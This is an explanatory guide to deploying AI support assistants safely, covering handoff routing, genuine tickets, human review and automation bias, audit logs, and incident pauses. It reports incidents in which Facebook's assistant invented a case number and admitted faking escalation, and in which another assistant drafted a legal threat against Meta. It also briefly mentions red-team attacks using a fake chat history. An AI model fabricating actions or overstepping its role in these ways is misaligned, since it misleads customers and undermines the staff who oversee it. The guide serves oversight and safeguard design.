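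Layers that use different information are a better choice. A payment permission does not depend on the wording of a message, so it still applies when a customer's unusual phrasing gets past the classifier. Page context also works in any language. For the 42 conversations in this example, a rule based on the payments page would probably help more than a third language model.

### Topic changes and messages with two topics

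The router should run on every message, because a request for an invoice can turn into a dispute later in the conversation. Its input should also include the last few turns and a stored record of what the conversation has been about, because replies such as "yes, that one" mean nothing alone.

The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, which a financial platform uses, keeps such a record. Its fixed rule for handoffs uses counts from this record, so a single word is not enough to trigger a handoff. After launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of 1,508 conversations correct, compared with 79.00% of 1,508 conversations handled by the platform's older system. Customers reached the two systems by different routes, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the customers and their questions. The reviewers judged whole conversations, and the developers did not report how accurate the handoffs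 were.

That system clears its stored state when the topic changes, so that details of one problem do not get mixed into the next. This makes sense for clarifying questions, but clearing a high-risk warning would be dangerous. If somebody reports that a stranger has got into their account and then asks how to export all the data, the second message may come from the stranger. A high-risk label should stay on the conversation until a person removes it.

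The move to a person should also come early. Wang and colleagues report that in the Alibaba experiment, workers who stepped in before the software called them often solved the problem and partly restored the customer's mood. Workers chose which chats to enter, so they may have picked the easier ones.

Messages with two topics cause a different error. "Where do I download invoices, and why did you charge me twice?" contains a routine question and a dispute. A classifier that gives only one label may choose the routine one. If the classifier instead scores each high-risk topic separately as yes or no, a single "yes" sends the message to a person.

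When a message contains both a routine question and a high-risk one, the simplest rule is to hand the whole message to a person. The firm could instead let the assistant explain where to find invoices, for example, and pass on a dispute, so the customer gets some help immediately. But the assistant must tell the customer that the dispute is still open. The firm also should not split questions that depend on each other, such as "If I cancel today, do I get this month back?"

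Current systems have difficulty keeping track of several requests. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) added a checker that runs each time the customer writes. It compares the customer's open requests with a stored map of the procedure and gives the assistant its next step. The share of tasks that GPT 5.4 completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over airline, retail and telecom tests. In telecom, where the procedures had the most steps, it rose from 19% to 61%. Even with the checker, more than a third of tasks failed at least once on average. The tests measured how well the assistant followed procedures, not how well it recognised topics.

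### What makes a handoff real

When any layer stops the assistant, the system should send a fixed reply and start a handoff. If the model writes the reply itself, it may guess at the answer or promise a refund. A fixed reply prevents that, but it is true only if the handoff happens.

Daniel Fisk Bennett, a content creator in Washington State, spent days asking Facebook's support assistant to change the name on his page so that he could get paid. When he asked whether it was really escalating his case, it said that it was, gave him a case number and said a human agent would reply soon. He later asked whether it had made up the ticket to satisfy him, and it answered, "I generated a fake Case ID to play along and provide a response", KIRO 7 reported. It then offered to try creating a real request.

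Mitchell dates the exchange to April 2026 and writes, without giving a source, that the assistant had no way to escalate. The assistant's admission is weak evidence, because Fisk Bennett's question suggested the answer and language models often agree with users' suggestions. Meta, which could have checked its ticket records, did not respond to three requests for comment from KIRO 7. Somebody fixed the name about a month after the trouble began, while the station was interviewing him.

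Whatever happened inside Meta's systems, a customer cannot tell a real case number from an invented one. The firm can prevent the problem by making four things happen before the customer hears that a person will reply:

- The support system, not the model, creates a ticket. Code copies the number into the fixed reply, and if the system returns no number, the reply gives another way to reach the firm.
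- The ticket enters a queue that people work through, with opening hours that match what the reply promises.
- A named person or team owns it. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard, a handoff between shifts takes effect only when the recipient accepts it. Until then, the previous owner should keep the task.
- The history goes with it. CHAP's handoffs include a summary, the current status, the next step and anything blocking progress.

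The agent should also receive the full conversation, because a model-written summary may leave out the detail that matters. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, agents see the customer's question, the conversation, the assistant's attempted answer and the help articles it considered. An agent at the example firm could then see that the assistant had given a customer an outdated seven-day limit, and correct the mistake.

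An assistant without a working route to a person may keep improvising. In September 2026 the Israeli news site ynet described a customer who had spent eight days trying to get Facebook's support assistant to fix a fault in the company's advertising system (וולמן, 2026, *כשה-AI מתהפך על הבוס*). According to the article, the assistant said it had run out of options, drafted a letter threatening to sue Meta, and estimated that the customer would win. Checking drafts for legal advice would probably have stopped the letter, but the customer would still have needed somebody to fix the fault.

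### Testing the routing

A routing test sends prepared messages through the whole system and records where each one goes. The messages should come from real conversations where possible, and should include misspellings, other languages, two-topic messages, changes of topic and attempts to manipulate the assistant. NatWest's detection rate of more than 90% for handoffs comes from a set of trigger phrases, and customers who phrase things differently may be harder to detect.

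The bank's testers also attacked the assistant through a copy of its web page, for example by inserting a false chat history. The developers fixed the weaknesses the testers found, then replayed the original attacks automatically. The example firm could likewise save every failure as a test and rerun all of the tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a rule.

The test has to be large enough to measure rare misses. If the router catches 194 of 200 high-risk test messages (97%), its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 94% to 99%. For the firm, that range means roughly 30 to 130 missed conversations a month.

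*SCOPE* tests whether software can judge handoffs after the fact. Its 286 test conversations cover all four combinations of whether the customer needed a person and whether the assistant provided one. A customer counts as needing a person after raising the same unresolved request at least three times, unless a message adds something new. The software must decide whether the assistant acted correctly, and guessing would score about 50%.

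Mazza and Levi compared giving a model the whole policy in one prompt with breaking the policy into small questions and combining the answers in ordinary code.

| Model | Whole policy in one prompt | Policy in small questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% |

Another automated method did slightly better on the two GPT models, and GPT-5.5 reached 89% when it was given the whole policy and used extended reasoning. Asking small questions therefore lets the firm use cheap models instead of expensive ones, which matters if it wants to check every conversation.

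Even a judge with 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms in real use, because most handoff decisions are right. Suppose the firm's assistant and router make the wrong decision in 300 of 10,000 conversations. The judge would flag 285 of these and 485 correct ones. Its flags would help staff choose which conversations to read, but would not be useful for counting errors.

The test also has two limits for high-risk topics. Its rule depends on repetition, but a person reporting a hijacked account should reach an agent after one message. The software also checks only the conversation. In an example program that Mazza and Levi include, a reply counts as a handoff if it tells the customer that a human agent will get in touch, so Facebook's invented case number would have passed. A firm's own test should look for the ticket in the support system and ignore what the assistant says about it.

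### Logs

Human agents see the 400 routine conversations that reach them by mistake and can mark them with one click. Unless a customer complains, though, nobody notices the 60 high-risk conversations that the assistant answers instead of sending to an agent.

The firm can look for them by reading a random sample of the assistant's conversations, but a sample of 500 would contain only about four. Reading the sample at three minutes per conversation would take 25 hours and cost $800. Staff will probably find more by starting with conversations where the classifier's score was just below the cut-off, where the draft check intervened, or where the customer came back within a week. The firm still needs a smaller random sample to estimate the total, because targeted searches miss errors that left none of these signs.

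To trace a miss, the firm needs a record of what each layer did. For every request, *Evidence-in-the-Loop* logs the topic it detected, the rules that matched, the scores of the articles it found and the reason for the final decision. The developers use these logs to tell whether a bad answer came from the search, a rule or the final choice. The example firm should add the version of each rule, the ticket number and the time an agent opened the ticket. These logs will contain account details and reports of distress, so the firm should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

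Each day, code can also search the logs for conversations in which the assistant told the customer to expect a person, and check that the support system created a ticket for each one. If a ticket is missing, the handoff was invented and nobody has been asked to reply to the customer.

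## Human review before an answer is sent

In forced human review, the assistant quickly drafts each answer and a person must approve it before it is sent. How well this protects customers depends mainly on how often the reviewer notices a wrong draft.

### The procedure

Suppose the example firm reviews every billing reply. When the customer writes about the double charge, the assistant drafts an answer and the system holds it in a queue. The reviewer sees the draft with the whole conversation, the policy passages the assistant used and the payments on the account. AWS warns that review becomes a formality if the reviewer sees the proposed action without the data behind it or its likely consequences.

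The screen should also show the date of each passage and link to the current policy, because a draft based on last year's refund page will match that page even if the policy has since changed.

The reviewer can approve the draft, edit it, or reject it and write a new answer. A reviewer who cannot judge the draft needs a way to pass it to somebody who can, because otherwise the quickest way to clear it is to approve it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* records passing a draft on as an abstention, so that nobody mistakes it for a failure to respond.

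The system then sends exactly the text that the reviewer approved and records the decision. AWS recommends logging who reviewed it, when the request arrived and when the reviewer responded. These times can reveal that a reviewer approved 40 long drafts in five seconds each, too quickly to have read them. In CHAP, the record of an edit includes what changed and why. The firm can use a note such as "removed seven-day limit, policy changed in March" to find the page it needs to fix.

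A reviewer's edits can create new risks, so some edits need a second review. CHAP describes a refund case in which a reviewer changes the amount of a credit. The new amount exceeds a limit, so a second reviewer has to approve it before the customer gets the money.

### Drafts that agents may ignore

Many support teams give human agents AI drafts without requiring anyone to review them. The agent is already handling the conversation and can send, edit or ignore the draft. With forced review, the reviewer usually first sees the customer's problem together with a finished answer, and has to deal with every draft, including the useless ones.

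*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of optional drafts, followed 5,172 support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The study also found signs that agents learned from the assistant.

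The gains were smaller in an experiment at Alibaba. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 Taobao agents, all with less than a year's experience. The company gave a randomly chosen half of them drafts that identified the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Access to these drafts shortened chats by 1.1% and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. It did not change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

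Agents who already had the highest ratings received lower ratings and had more repeat contacts when they had the drafts. They used the drafts less than other agents did, so careless acceptance probably doesn't explain the decline. Ni and colleagues think the drafts disrupted how these agents switched between simultaneous chats.

On an average day, an agent with access sent drafts unchanged in 22% of chats and edited them first in another 7%. Over the four weeks, the share sent unchanged rose while the edited share stayed about the same. Agents may have learned which drafts to trust or started checking less, and it is impossible to tell which from the trend alone.

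A firm that forces review should not expect the 15% gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. When review is optional, an agent who thinks a draft is poor can ignore it with almost no effort, but a forced reviewer has to read it, reject it and start again.

### How often reviewers miss errors

One of the closest parallels to forced review is the way some doctors answer patients' online messages. At several large American health systems, a language model drafts the replies and a clinician decides what to send. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts. In three live trials, clinicians initially used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. In a separate study with invented patients, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

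The low rates of use show that clinicians did not send whatever the software produced, but they don't show whether clinicians noticed errors in the drafts they did use. Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 simulation in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 20 primary care doctors patient messages with AI drafts and planted errors in four of the drafts. Most of the doctors missed each error, and 35–45% sent the faulty draft unchanged. The study was small, and the doctors may have been less careful because no real patient was at risk, but they were qualified and checking answers in their own field.

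A likely cause is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. When most drafts are right and all of them read well, checking feels like wasted effort. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

An experiment with radiologists shows how strong it can be. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

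| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experts who could judge the images well usually failed to do so when they had already been shown a wrong answer. However, the AI product was fictitious, and rating an image is very different from checking a refund.

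Training people about AI does not stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who saw unaltered recommendations.

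That trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a comparison with no advice. Correct AI advice helped considerably, but wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved with no advice.

Reviewers do much better in some kinds of work. According to *For the record*, a review of research on medical note-taking, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated a note knows roughly what it should contain, and a misheard drug name looks odd. Missing information is harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. A support reviewer could easily approve a draft that correctly explains a refund but leaves out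 the deadline for claiming it.

No published experiment appears to measure how many wrong drafts customer-service reviewers catch before sending. The closest is an experiment in which Alibaba workers supervised an AI system, although the system's replies went straight to customers. Of the 11,069 chats that Wang and colleagues classified, workers joined 12% on their own initiative and another 53% after an alert from monitoring software. The AI system finished the remaining 35% alone, and customers rated those chats 0.86 points lower than comparable chats with people. People supervising an assistant may therefore depend heavily on software alerts to know when to check a chat.

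### What review does to a 5% error rate

Suppose 5% of the assistant's billing drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those. Of the example firm's 1,200 billing drafts a month, 60 are wrong. Reviewers catch 36 and approve 24, so 2% of the billing answers customers receive are wrong.

This is the same error rate as when the firm's agents write unaided, which was 2% in the earlier calculations. Review would make the answers cheaper but no more accurate. If reviewers catch only a third of the wrong drafts, which would fit the simulation with primary care doctors, 40 customers get a wrong answer, and review is worse than having people write the answers themselves.

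Whether the saving is worth it depends on the cost of an error. If a review takes five minutes, it costs $2.67, compared with $8 for an agent who spends fifteen minutes writing. The average cost per question, including errors, is then:

| Arrangement | An error costs $200 | An error costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | $10.00 | $100.00 |
| Agent writes unaided | $12.00 | $48.00 |
| Review that catches 60% | $6.67 | $42.67 |
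| Review that catches a third | $9.33 | $69.33 |

For billing questions, even weak review is the cheapest arrangement, because it saves more in staff time than the extra errors cost. For legal questions, review would cost less than an unaided agent only if reviewers caught at least 55% of the wrong drafts.

Reviewers can also make mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes the risks people create by intervening among those that good oversight has to reduce. If the firm's reviewers also introduce errors into 1% of the correct drafts, about 11 more customers get a wrong answer each month, and the error rate rises to nearly 3%.

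The calculation depends heavily on the five-minute review time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which found that doctors may spend longer editing an AI draft than writing the reply themselves. In one live trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading, saved no time replying and sent longer messages. If reviewing takes the firm's staff fifteen minutes, it costs as much as writing, and the firm gains only if reviewers catch more than 60% of the errors.

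### Green's argument that review can legitimise a bad system

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human review can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys about 40 policies that tell officials to oversee algorithmic decisions. Green argues that the evidence shows people cannot do the checking these policies expect, so the policies give a false sense of security that makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

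The same could happen at a company. A manager who would never let an untested assistant answer refund questions alone might let it draft the answers because "a person checks everything". If the reviewers then approve a wrong answer, the manager can blame them, even though they had only thirty seconds per draft and no access to the payment records.

One reply is that people can oversee these systems if the conditions are right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions:

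- The overseer can change the outcome.
- The overseer can find out enough about the system and the case to judge it.
- The overseer has enough self-control to act on that judgement, which tiredness can undermine.
- The overseer intends to do the job properly.

It also suggests that the European Union's AI Act, which has an article on human oversight, could benefit from conditions like these. They help explain why human review can fail. A reviewer who sees only the draft lacks the knowledge to judge it, and one who has cleared 200 drafts that day may no longer be able to concentrate.

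Another reply is that imperfect review still helps. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors stops 36 wrong answers a month from reaching the example firm's customers. Green could accept this and still object to using the reviewer to justify launching the assistant. He proposes that an institution should first justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it as the policy assumes.

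That burden is hard to meet for a government algorithm that predicts whether someone will commit a crime, because nobody can quickly check the prediction. It is much easier for a support team, which can give its reviewers a hundred old questions with known answers and count the errors they miss. For support teams, Green's argument is therefore a stronger reason to test reviewers before relying on them than to give up on review.

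### Making review more careful

**Limits on volume.** Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). At five minutes each, the example firm's 1,200 monthly billing drafts would take 100 hours to review. If the firm schedules only 40 hours, reviewers will have two minutes per draft and will have to skip some checks. Managers should avoid rewarding reviewers for how many drafts they clear per hour.

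There seems to be no good evidence on how many drafts a support reviewer can check properly in a day. At Alibaba, support agents used optional drafts less when handling more chats at once. A reviewer whose approval is required cannot ignore the draft under the same pressure, and approving it is usually faster than rejecting it.

The firm can also reduce the number of drafts that people review. AWS describes standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a narrow pattern once and later cases that match it go through automatically. The firm might do this for a fixed reply explaining where to download an invoice. A standing approval for all "billing replies" would be too broad, because no billing reply would then be reviewed.

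**Planted errors.** People tend to miss things they rarely see. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports use software that adds images of fake weapons to real X-rays, which keeps screeners alert and shows how well they are doing.

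A support team can do the same with copies of old conversations, so that no customer waits for an answer. The errors should resemble real ones, such as an outdated policy or a missing deadline, and reviewers should learn immediately what they missed. If the example firm's reviewers catch 36 of 60 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 48% and 72%. The evidence that planting errors helps reviewers comes from visual searches, so its effect on reading drafts is uncertain, but measuring the catch rate is useful even if reviewers do not improve.

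The firm cannot get the same information from the number of edits, because a reviewer who changes very little may be careless or may have received good drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes and left 15% of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 2% to 69% of words.

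The system can hide the AI's draft until the reviewer has written down what the answer should be, such as "duplicate payment, refund in full". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this approach and two others that made people think before accepting an AI suggestion. With about 200 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that showing an AI system's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

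Having reviewers write their own decision first uses up some of the time that review was supposed to save. A one-line decision is quick to write for a refund request, but for a question about a contract it takes almost as long as a full answer. The firm could require a written decision first for refunds above a certain amount and for a random sample of the rest.

**Ratings from other models.** Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to tell reviewers which drafts look doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the planted-error design with 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three other models' assessments. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points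 higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

The doctors received both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. A green light could also make reviewers less careful if all the models rely on the same outdated refund page.

The reviewer should know the policy well and have the authority to act on it. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still followed more than half of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

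Reviewers also have less reason to let a mistake pass when they have the authority to correct it. Suppose the assistant drafts a polite refusal, but the reviewer believes the customer deserves a refund. A reviewer who can't approve the refund must either send the draft or argue with another department, and will often send the draft.

Wang and colleagues say that specialists who only supervise AI systems may notice trouble sooner, but can gradually lose their knowledge of customers' problems and wear themselves out. Their experiment did not test such specialists. The example firm could instead ask its billing agents to spend part of each day on review and the rest answering disputes themselves.

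Planted errors are probably the best place to start, because the firm can use them to test whether any of the other remedies works on its own drafts.

### When review is enough

Review works best when a reviewer can check a draft quickly against a reliable record. A reply about a double charge is a good candidate because the reviewer only has to look at two payments and one policy page, and a missed mistake costs about $200.

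Human review works less well when checking a draft takes as long as answering the question. To check a draft that explains what clause 9 of a contract means for one customer, the reviewer has to read and interpret the contract, and may read it less carefully after seeing the draft answer. For legal questions, the firm should keep human-only routing until it has shown that its reviewers catch well over half of the wrong drafts and still save time.

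Reviewers cannot catch some mistakes by reading the draft. For example, they cannot tell from "I've sent the reset link to your new address" whether the customer owns the account, so access requests still need an enforced identity check. Reports of danger or a crisis cannot wait in a review queue.

Review is also a poor choice when no reviewers are available. Human-only routing makes customers wait too, but no AI answer can be sent automatically when a timer runs out.

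When review is an interim control, the firm has to be careful about using the review log to decide when to end it, because the log leaves out errors that reviewers miss. If 8% of billing drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, the log will show corrections to 4.8% of drafts. The assistant will appear to be 95.2% accurate, above the 94% threshold for answering alone, when it is actually 92% accurate. The firm can correct for this by dividing the recorded error rate by the catch rate it measured with planted errors (4.8% / 60% = 8%).

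## Pausing automated answers and approving their return

Even a well-tested assistant will sometimes give a wrong answer that it will repeat to the next customer. The firm then has to pause automated answers on that topic before it understands the cause. They should resume only when the accountable owner, the named person responsible for the assistant's output on that topic, approves.

Suppose the example firm lets its assistant answer billing questions, about 40 a day. On a Monday the firm drops the seven-day limit on refunds for duplicate charges, but nobody updates the page that the assistant searches. About ten customers a day ask questions that depend on this page, and the assistant quotes them the old limit. On Thursday morning a human agent takes over one of these conversations, reads the history and notices the mistake.

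### Detecting the problem and deciding to pause

The agent needs a way to report what she has found. In its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), written mainly for security teams, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends channels for staff reports, customer complaints and suppliers' alerts alongside automated monitoring.

She also needs to know that a wrong answer counts as an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a widely used guide for security teams from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a definition that covers threats to the security of information or systems, and breaches of law or security policy. A false statement about refunds, with no attacker and no leaked data, would usually fall outside it. The Coalition for Secure AI counts harmful or unexpected answers as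 incidents, but leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds for acting.

Pausing automated answers makes sense when an error has a shared cause that will keep producing errors, such as an outdated page, or when separate errors become unusually frequent. A firm that paused after every wrong answer would rarely have its assistant switched on. The example firm, for instance, accepted about 24 wrong answers a month by letting an assistant with 98% accuracy answer billing questions. At that accuracy, four or more wrong billing answers in one day should happen by chance only about once in four months, so four confirmed errors in a day would be a reasonable trigger.

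When the agent makes her report, nobody knows whether she is right. Microsoft advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel, and the example firm's costs support this. If she is right, the assistant will mislead about ten customers today, at a cost of $2,000. Sending all 40 billing conversations to people costs $320 either way, so the pause is worth it if the chance that she is right is above 16% ($320 ÷ $2,000). If the firm can pause only the ten conversations that depend on the refund page, the cost is $80 and the threshold falls to 4%.

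Someone also has to save the conversation, the passages the assistant found, the prompt and the model version as evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends taking copies before containment, partly because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. A support team can usually pause first, since sending billing questions to people doesn't destroy any evidence. But the team should make its copies before deleting the page or rewriting the prompt, because those changes do destroy evidence.

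### How much to switch off

| What the firm switches off | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Staff know exactly which statement is wrong | A reworded question may still produce it |
| One topic | The fault affects one subject, such as refunds | The router misses some questions on the topic |
| One tool | The assistant takes wrong actions, such as refunding twice | The assistant may still claim to have acted |
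| Everything | Nobody knows how far the fault extends | Customers also lose the answers that were right |

Withdrawing single answers can miss other wordings of the same question. In January 2026, after the *Guardian* reported that the AI summaries above Google's search results gave misleading information about liver blood tests, Google stopped showing summaries for some searches about the tests' normal range. The newspaper then found that slightly different wordings still produced summaries. A topic rule would have caught more of those searches, but it would also have removed some accurate summaries.

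The example firm can combine the two approaches. A topic rule sends refund questions to people. A check on drafts holds any reply that mentions a seven-day limit, which catches some questions the router misses.

Some companies have withdrawn a single product or component. In January 2025 the British bank Virgin Money removed a chatbot that had objected to a customer's use of the word "virgin". The bank told Fortune (2025) that this was one of its older chatbots and not typical of its other AI tools for customers, which it apparently left running. A year earlier, the delivery company DPD disabled the AI part of its online chat after a faulty update (Fortune, 2024).

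Undoing a recent change can make a longer pause unnecessary. Mitchell reports that Woolworths' assistant Olive began mentioning its "mother" to customers after a change meant to make it more personable, which the company quickly reversed. Undoing a change only works if the earlier version was sound, and at the example firm the earlier version of the refund page is the problem.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation may suspend a whole system unnecessarily if it cannot tell how far an incident reaches. This is a reason to build a separate pause switch for each topic and tool in advance, since nobody will have time to write them during an incident. If staff still cannot tell how far the fault extends, they should pause broadly and narrow the pause as they learn more.

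A pause also has to cover every place where the assistant answers. The firm may run the assistant in chat, email and phone menus, with a separate setting for each, and a review queue may hold drafts that the system will send when a timer runs out. NIST warns that an incident can continue on systems that nobody thought to check. After the firm switches off billing answers, somebody should send a refund question through every channel and confirm that none produces an automated reply.

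### What customers see, and who needs a correction

During the pause, customers with billing questions should see a fixed message saying that a person will reply, by when, and what to do if the matter is urgent. The firm does not have to explain the fault to everyone, but it should not call the pause "scheduled maintenance". The assistant may already have misled customers in the middle of a conversation, so their message should add, "Please do not rely on our earlier answer about refund deadlines until a colleague has checked it."

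Some automatic messages have to stay on. The crisis message for a customer in danger and the manufacturer's instructions for a burning charger are fixed texts, so a fault in the model's answers is no reason to remove them.

CSIRO notes that once an operator switches off the AI component, the results depend heavily on the quality of everything else, which in a support department is mainly the staff and the pages they read. The firm's human agents may be using the same outdated refund page as the assistant, so the supervisor has to tell them the current rule when the assistant stops answering.

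Customers who received the wrong answer need a correction, and most of them will not know to ask for one. If the firm logs which passages the assistant retrieves, it can list every conversation since Monday that used the refund page, which should be about 30. One person can read them in an hour and a half, at three minutes each, and then write to every customer who was told about the seven-day limit. If the logs do not show which page the assistant used, the firm should write to all the customers who asked about refunds that week.

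The correction should state what the assistant got wrong, give the current rule and offer to fix any problem the error caused. If the records clearly show a duplicate charge, the firm can refund it without asking the customer to apply again. A person should write or approve the correction, because the assistant may still be wrong about refunds.

Corrections should go out before the diagnosis is complete. A customer who learns the right rule early may not yet have cancelled, bought something or given up on money they are owed. NIST treats notifying affected customers as part of responding to an incident, rather than as a task for afterwards.

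### Diagnosis, and the Who Gives A Crap case

The toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap, whose assistant confirmed a mistyped price in July 2026, followed several of these steps. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* reports that the mistyped email implied a rise from $1.38 to $2.90 a roll. The assistant told the customer that the subscription "will indeed be changing" to 24 rolls at $69.50, and apologised for unclear messaging.

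The company said it shut the assistant down "immediately" once it learned of the error. According to Mitchell, it also emailed the customer a correction, then found and fixed the root cause. It was still deciding what part AI should play in its support.

Neither account gives the time between the false answer and the shutdown, so it is hard to judge how quick "immediately" was. Neither mentions a search for other customers with mistyped emails. Shutting down the whole assistant was a reasonable first step because the company could not yet know how many customers the error had reached. If the error turned out to involve only one email, pausing answers to price questions would have been enough from then on.

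The company did not say what the root cause was, and there were at least two faults, the typo in the email and the assistant's failure to check it. If the company corrected only the email, the assistant could confirm the next typo too. Meta, by contrast, tied the relaunch of its account recovery tool to a specific repair, a working check on email addresses.

The example firm also has two faults to fix. The refund page is out of date, which takes five minutes to correct. The firm also doesn't require anyone to update the page when the policy changes, and until it does, it can expect the same incident after the next policy change. The owner should end the pause only after both faults are fixed.

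When the cause of an incident is less obvious, the team has to use the logs to find which step failed. Before changing anything, it should replay the original conversation many times, because it can't show that a repair worked if it never reproduced the mistake. If the assistant makes the mistake in one run out of ten, a single replay probably won't show it. The team would need 29 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

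The Coalition for Secure AI recommends reviewing an incident within one to two weeks of resolving it, and focusing on faults in the system rather than on blame. At the example firm, the agent who spotted the error and the manager who changed the policy will both still remember what happened if the review is held that soon.

### Why many people can pause but only one can approve a return

Any human agent at the example firm should be able to pause automated answers on a topic. Supervisors, engineers on call and the security team should also be able to switch off a tool or the whole assistant, and monitoring software can do so automatically when errors or requests rise unusually fast. Only the accountable owner should be able to approve turning automated answers back on.

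Restoring automated billing answers too early costs the firm more than pausing them needlessly. If an agent makes a needless pause, the firm loses $320 a day until somebody corrects it, but colleagues notice the extra conversations within minutes. If somebody restores the answers too early, customers keep receiving confident wrong answers and the firm loses $2,000 a day, which it may not discover for days.

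Pausing the assistant and approving its return also require different information. One bad answer can justify a pause, and a junior agent is often the first to see it. Approving a return requires judging the repair, the test results and the remaining risk. If five people could approve it, each might assume that another had read the test results, and whoever most wanted the assistant back would probably approve it first.

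Agents will pause automated answers only if they don't expect trouble for getting it wrong. Microsoft recommends letting staff escalate concerns without fear of blame. A manager who criticises an agent for a needless pause saves the firm $320 but teaches the whole team to wait next time.

Published guidance is more specific about stopping an AI system than about restarting it. NIST's incident guide says a firm's policy should state which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down technology. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes an example table of roles for taking a model offline, where an incident commander is accountable, engineers do the work and lawyers advise. The table has no row for bringing the model back online. For recovery, the framework calls for "required approvals" and approval by leadership at key stages, but does not say which leader should give them.

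NIST's separate AI guidance has a similar gap. *Manage*, part of a playbook that accompanies NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, covers temporary and permanent removal of an AI system. It recommends setting deactivation thresholds in advance, reviewing root causes and establishing criteria for redeploying updated components. It does not specify who should apply those criteria or how much testing is enough. NIST is revising the framework, so later versions may be more specific.

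General guidance has to suit hospitals and banks as well as software firms, so it can hardly prescribe one approver or one test, but a support department can specify both. It can also act faster than the Coalition's table implies, because an agent can pause refund answers for a morning and tell the lawyers afterwards.

### When the owner is absent, biased or slow

If only the owner can approve the return of automated answers, the repair may be ready while the owner is asleep or on holiday. The firm can name a deputy in advance with the same authority, preferably someone other than the engineer who made the repair. If neither is available, the pause continues. Having agents answer billing questions for a weekend costs the example firm about $640 in their time, assuming it has agents on duty, which is less than the cost of one day of wrong refund answers.

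A more serious problem is that the owner may have a commercial interest in ending the pause. The head of billing support may have a target for the containment rate, which falls with every day of the pause. The firm could give the decision to somebody with no such target, but a lawyer or risk manager would have the opposite bias, because they are blamed for wrong answers and get no credit for fast ones. The firm should probably keep an owner who knows the topic and limit what the owner can decide. It should fix the pass mark before the incident, have somebody outside the billing team grade the answers, and give the owner no power to approve a return after a failed test. The firm can also charge the cost of wrong answers to the owner's budget, so that both wrong answers and long pauses count against the owner.

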